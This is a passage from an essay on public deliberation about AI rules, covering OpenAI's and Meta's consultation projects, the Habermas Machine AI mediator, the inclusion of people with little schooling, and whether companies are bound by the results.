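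In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of choosing rules for AI, and said that the results would not bind its decisions. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes how one team combined online dialogue, expert review and a final vote to write guidelines on medical advice, vaccine information and wars. The process took two weeks, cost about $10,000 and involved more than 1,500 Americans. Between 75% and 81% supported the guidelines, with at least 70% support at every level of education. Such broad agreement is encouraging, though people can more easily agree on general guidelines than on what an assistant should do in a hard case.

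OpenAI later used public input to change its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. The company's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests and explained their choices. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the disagreements suggested, deferred others and rejected the rest.

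Participants in this project worked alone, so it resembled a rating task more than a mini-public. They could write their reasons in their own language but had to be able to read English. They judged each case without weighing one principle against another, for example freedom to write erotica against the safety of children. OpenAI lists this as a limitation and says it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

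### Discussion in company forums

Meta has paid for more public deliberation than Anthropic or OpenAI. It has worked with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, on a series of forums. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes one in October 2023, when 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States spent a weekend discussing 38 proposals about chatbots. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the queue of speakers, prompted people who had not spoken and intervened if someone was rude. Participants could watch the briefing as a video instead of reading it.

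Schooling varied a lot between countries. About 68% of the American participants and 54% of the Spanish ones had at least some tertiary education, compared with 23% of the Brazilians. About 8% of the Brazilians, 3% of the Americans and 1% of the Spaniards had primary education or less, or about 41 people out of 1,143. (The German figures use different categories.) The organisers weighted the results by education, which gave people with little schooling more influence on the published percentages. It did not give them more influence on the conversation, since most groups of ten would have had nobody with no more than a primary education.

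After the weekend, participants in all four countries viewed AI more favourably. The share who said it had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. The sponsor makes chatbots, but an advisory committee had vetted the briefing. The share who agreed that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data also rose by more than 11 percentage points in Spain and the United States, which suggests that the briefing did not simply promote chatbots.

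The organisers also surveyed 1,108 people who had expressed interest but were not invited. This control group helps to separate the effect of the discussions from that of other influences, such as news stories that weekend. It helps less with selection bias, because 74% of the control group completed the second survey, while only 39% of those invited to the discussions attended. Those who attended may have been unusually willing to change their minds about chatbots.

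Changed opinions are only indirect evidence that people understand a subject better. People may change their minds because they heard a good argument or because someone confident kept repeating a bad one. A short factual test before and after deliberation, with separate results for people with little schooling, would measure understanding better. Participants in the 2023 forum also debated general proposals. To oversee a particular system, they would need records of what it had done, which a company can easily leave out of a briefing.

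Later forums discussed AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) covers one held in October 2024. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes another in November 2025, when Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, consulted 503 people in the United States and India. Participants were comfortable with agents for low-risk tasks and wary of them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to riskier uses if the agent had to ask for approval before acting. A person who struggles with numbers might still approve a wrong payment without noticing the mistake. Stanford planned a successor with more companies for 2026.

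### Whether people with little schooling are heard

Even among people who take part, some may have much more influence than others. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the American political scientist Lynn Sanders argued that calm arguments in general terms carry more weight in discussions, that some people are better at making them, and that listeners take some speakers more seriously than others whatever they say. Sanders drew partly on research into American juries, in which men and people with high-status jobs tended to talk more. In a mini-public on payslips, a claimant might say, "They stopped my money and my boss never gave me one." A lawyer might say that the rule places an unfair burden of proof on claimants. They are making much the same point, but the lawyer's version is more likely to reach the final report.

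Lupia and Norton (2017) are also sceptical. In *Inequality Is Always in the Room*, they argue that language itself carries differences in power, so fair rules for taking turns cannot by themselves make people equal. If they are right, a silent vote may sometimes be fairer to a less educated person than a discussion, because the vote counts fully however badly that person explains it.

Experience in Uganda suggests that good design can at least reduce the problem. *Applying Deliberative Democracy in Africa* (Fishkin, Mayega and colleagues, 2017) describes Deliberative Polls in two rural districts, Bududa and Butaleja, where many people had little schooling. The organisers explained the choices by video and in spoken discussion, so participants did not have to read a briefing to consider hard questions, such as whether people should move away from land at risk of landslides or floods. The samples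 resembled the local population in background and opinions, and participants' views changed substantially. The researchers found no sign that inequality had distorted the results. *Deliberation for Development* (Chirawurah, Fishkin and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar event on water, sanitation and food in the Ghanaian city of Tamale.

These polls are strong evidence that people with low literacy can deliberate about difficult policies, but weaker evidence that everyone had equal influence. Researchers usually test for domination by checking whether opinions move towards those initially held by men, richer people or more educated people. Suppose 70% of educated participants and 40% of the others support a plan beforehand, and 70% of both groups support it afterwards. The educated participants may have dominated, or they may have shared useful information. If both groups start at 60%,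 the test can't detect domination. Farmers in Bududa are also more familiar with landslides than most people are with a language model's rules.

Records of who speaks give more direct evidence. Indian law provides for village assemblies, called gram sabhas, that all adult residents may attend. *Dignity through Discourse* (Rao and Sanyal, 2010) found that poor and low-caste villagers used these meetings to demand benefits and claim respect in public. *Deliberative Democracy in an Unequal World* (Parthasarathy, Rao and Palaniswamy, 2019) analysed transcripts of meetings in the state of Tamil Nadu. Villagers challenged officials and asked for information, but women were less likely than men to speak, set the topic or get a relevant reply. Where the law reserved the leadership of the village council for a woman, women were more likely to get a relevant reply but hardly more likely to speak.

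Gram sabhas are open meetings, with no selection by lot and no trained moderators for small groups. They show what can happen without a mini-public's safeguards, but Tamil Nadu and Uganda differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of those safeguards. The effect of reserved leadership suggests that counting how often each person speaks would miss part of the problem. A moderator should also check whether anyone answered the claimant who said that the boss never gave out payslips.

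### Discussion through an AI mediator

An AI mediator could prevent some people from dominating by talking, because participants never have to compete for attention. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It worked in five steps, usually with groups of five people in the United Kingdom:

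1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a reward model predicts how each person would rank them.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings, as in an election, and shows the group the leading statements.
4. The members rank these, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
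5. The system revises the statement, and the members vote again.

In the main comparison, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were ordinary participants with some training and a financial incentive, so the result is weak evidence of how the machine would compare with a professional. The revisions had a larger effect. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time, and in a further experiment, this was not just because they had spent longer on it.

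Groups were also less divided afterwards, which did not happen when people exchanged views without a mediator. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, the machine at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, then gave the minority extra weight after receiving the criticisms. The researchers replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a sample that matched the UK population demographically.

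The design creates a new difficulty, though, for people who find writing hard. Opinions had to be between 10 and 200 words long, and averaged 65. The same essay warns that the reward model may misread people who struggle to express their views, and so favour the articulate. A human moderator who didn't understand the claimant's remark about payslips could ask about it, whereas the Habermas Machine would have predicted a ranking from whatever the claimant had written. The later vote allows some correction, but only among the statements the system offers. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues more broadly that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation, not replace them.

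*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, a large part of the burden of taking part. But participants who never hear the arguments have little chance to learn from them, and people with low literacy would find it hard to check from a transcript whether the agent had represented them properly.

### Who accepts the invitation

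Most people decline to take part in mini-publics. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) reports that usually 2% to 5% of the people invited are willing to take part. For the 2023 Meta forum, YouGov interviewed 16,344 people. Of these, 34% were interested, and 39% of the interested people who were invited took part. These rates imply that about 13% of the people interviewed would have attended if the organisers had invited everyone who was interested. This is well above 5%, but YouGov drew on people who had already signed up to answer surveys.

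Refusals matter most if they are related to skill. Suppose 26% of the people who receive the benefits office's 10,000 letters have low literacy, and 2% of them accept, compared with 6% of everyone else. The office then has 52 volunteers with low literacy and 444 others. A simple random draw of 50 volunteers would include about five with low literacy, or one in each group of ten. A quota of 26% would raise this to 13, or two or three in each group, and they might then find it easier to say that they had not understood something.

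A quota for schooling is easier to apply than one for literacy, but it would close only part of the gap, because among people who left school early, those who read well are probably more likely to answer a letter. The office could invite people by phone or in person, pay them for their time and tell them that nobody will have to read aloud or write. A mini-public could then plausibly include more people with low literacy than any of the rater pools whose levels of schooling have been published.

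### What happens to the result

The table compares the main projects. The link between discussion and changes to a model has so far been weak.

| Project | People | How they took part | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 in the US | Voted on statements online | An experimental model; one principle later used for Claude |
| Konya and colleagues, 2023 | Over 1,500 in the US | Online dialogue and a final vote | Draft guidelines, not binding on OpenAI |
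| Meta forum, 2023 | 1,545 in four countries | A weekend of discussion by video | Findings for Meta's teams |
| Meta forum, 2024 | 887 in five countries | Discussion of AI agents | Findings for Meta's teams |
| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 in 19 countries | Ranked answers alone | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Industry-Wide Forum, 2025 | 503 in the US and India | Discussion of AI agents | Findings for six companies |

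The projects with a documented effect on a model or its rules involved little or no discussion, while Meta has not attributed any particular model change to its forums. Meta says it works with teams across the company so that the findings inform product and policy decisions. Shortly before the 2023 results were published, a Meta representative told Democracy Technologies that the company was still working out how best to use such input, but that its commitment was "very real". Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists what participants wanted without promising to act on it. Because Meta has not agreed to be bound by the results, the forums have no authority in Coyne's sense.

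The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes another way the public might influence AI. The organisation consulted more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries in 2025, and it turns public priorities into tests that developers and governments can run on models. In one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 107 criteria for judging political bias. A published test can embarrass a company that fails it, even if the company never sought the public's opinion. The organisation reports that its tests influenced how developers tuned and released models in 2025, but this is its own account, and it gives no example that an outsider could check.

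Public bodies have gone further. Small and colleagues report that Taiwan's government used Polis to help decide how to regulate Uber and Airbnb. In the United States, patients, doctors and other experts debated the algorithm used to decide who receives a donated kidney. The debate led to a new formula with ten factors, but the change took 20 years. In both cases, the public advised an institution that could enforce its decision.

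Local government may be the easiest place to try public deliberation on AI. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how the county should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. In October 2025, Stanford consulted 202 people across the country and 52 in Colorado about that state's law on automated decisions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. A county or state can make its suppliers follow a recommendation by writing it into contracts or laws.

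It is much harder to see who could bind the leading AI companies. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials are making the important decisions without political accountability. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. Independence would stop a sponsor from choosing convenient questions or suppressing the answers. But an assembly independent of every government would have no police or courts, so states or companies would have to agree in advance to carry out its decisions.

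The benefits office could make such an agreement at little cost. It could promise to adopt any payslip rule that 70% of the panel supports, unless the rule is unlawful, and to explain any refusal in public within 60 days. It could invite the panel back after six months to look at 200 randomly chosen claims with missing payslips. If the system were still breaking the rule in 2% of such cases, the sample would have a 98% chance of including at least one violation. An analyst could pick out the violations and read the details aloud, and the members would judge whether the office had kept its promise.
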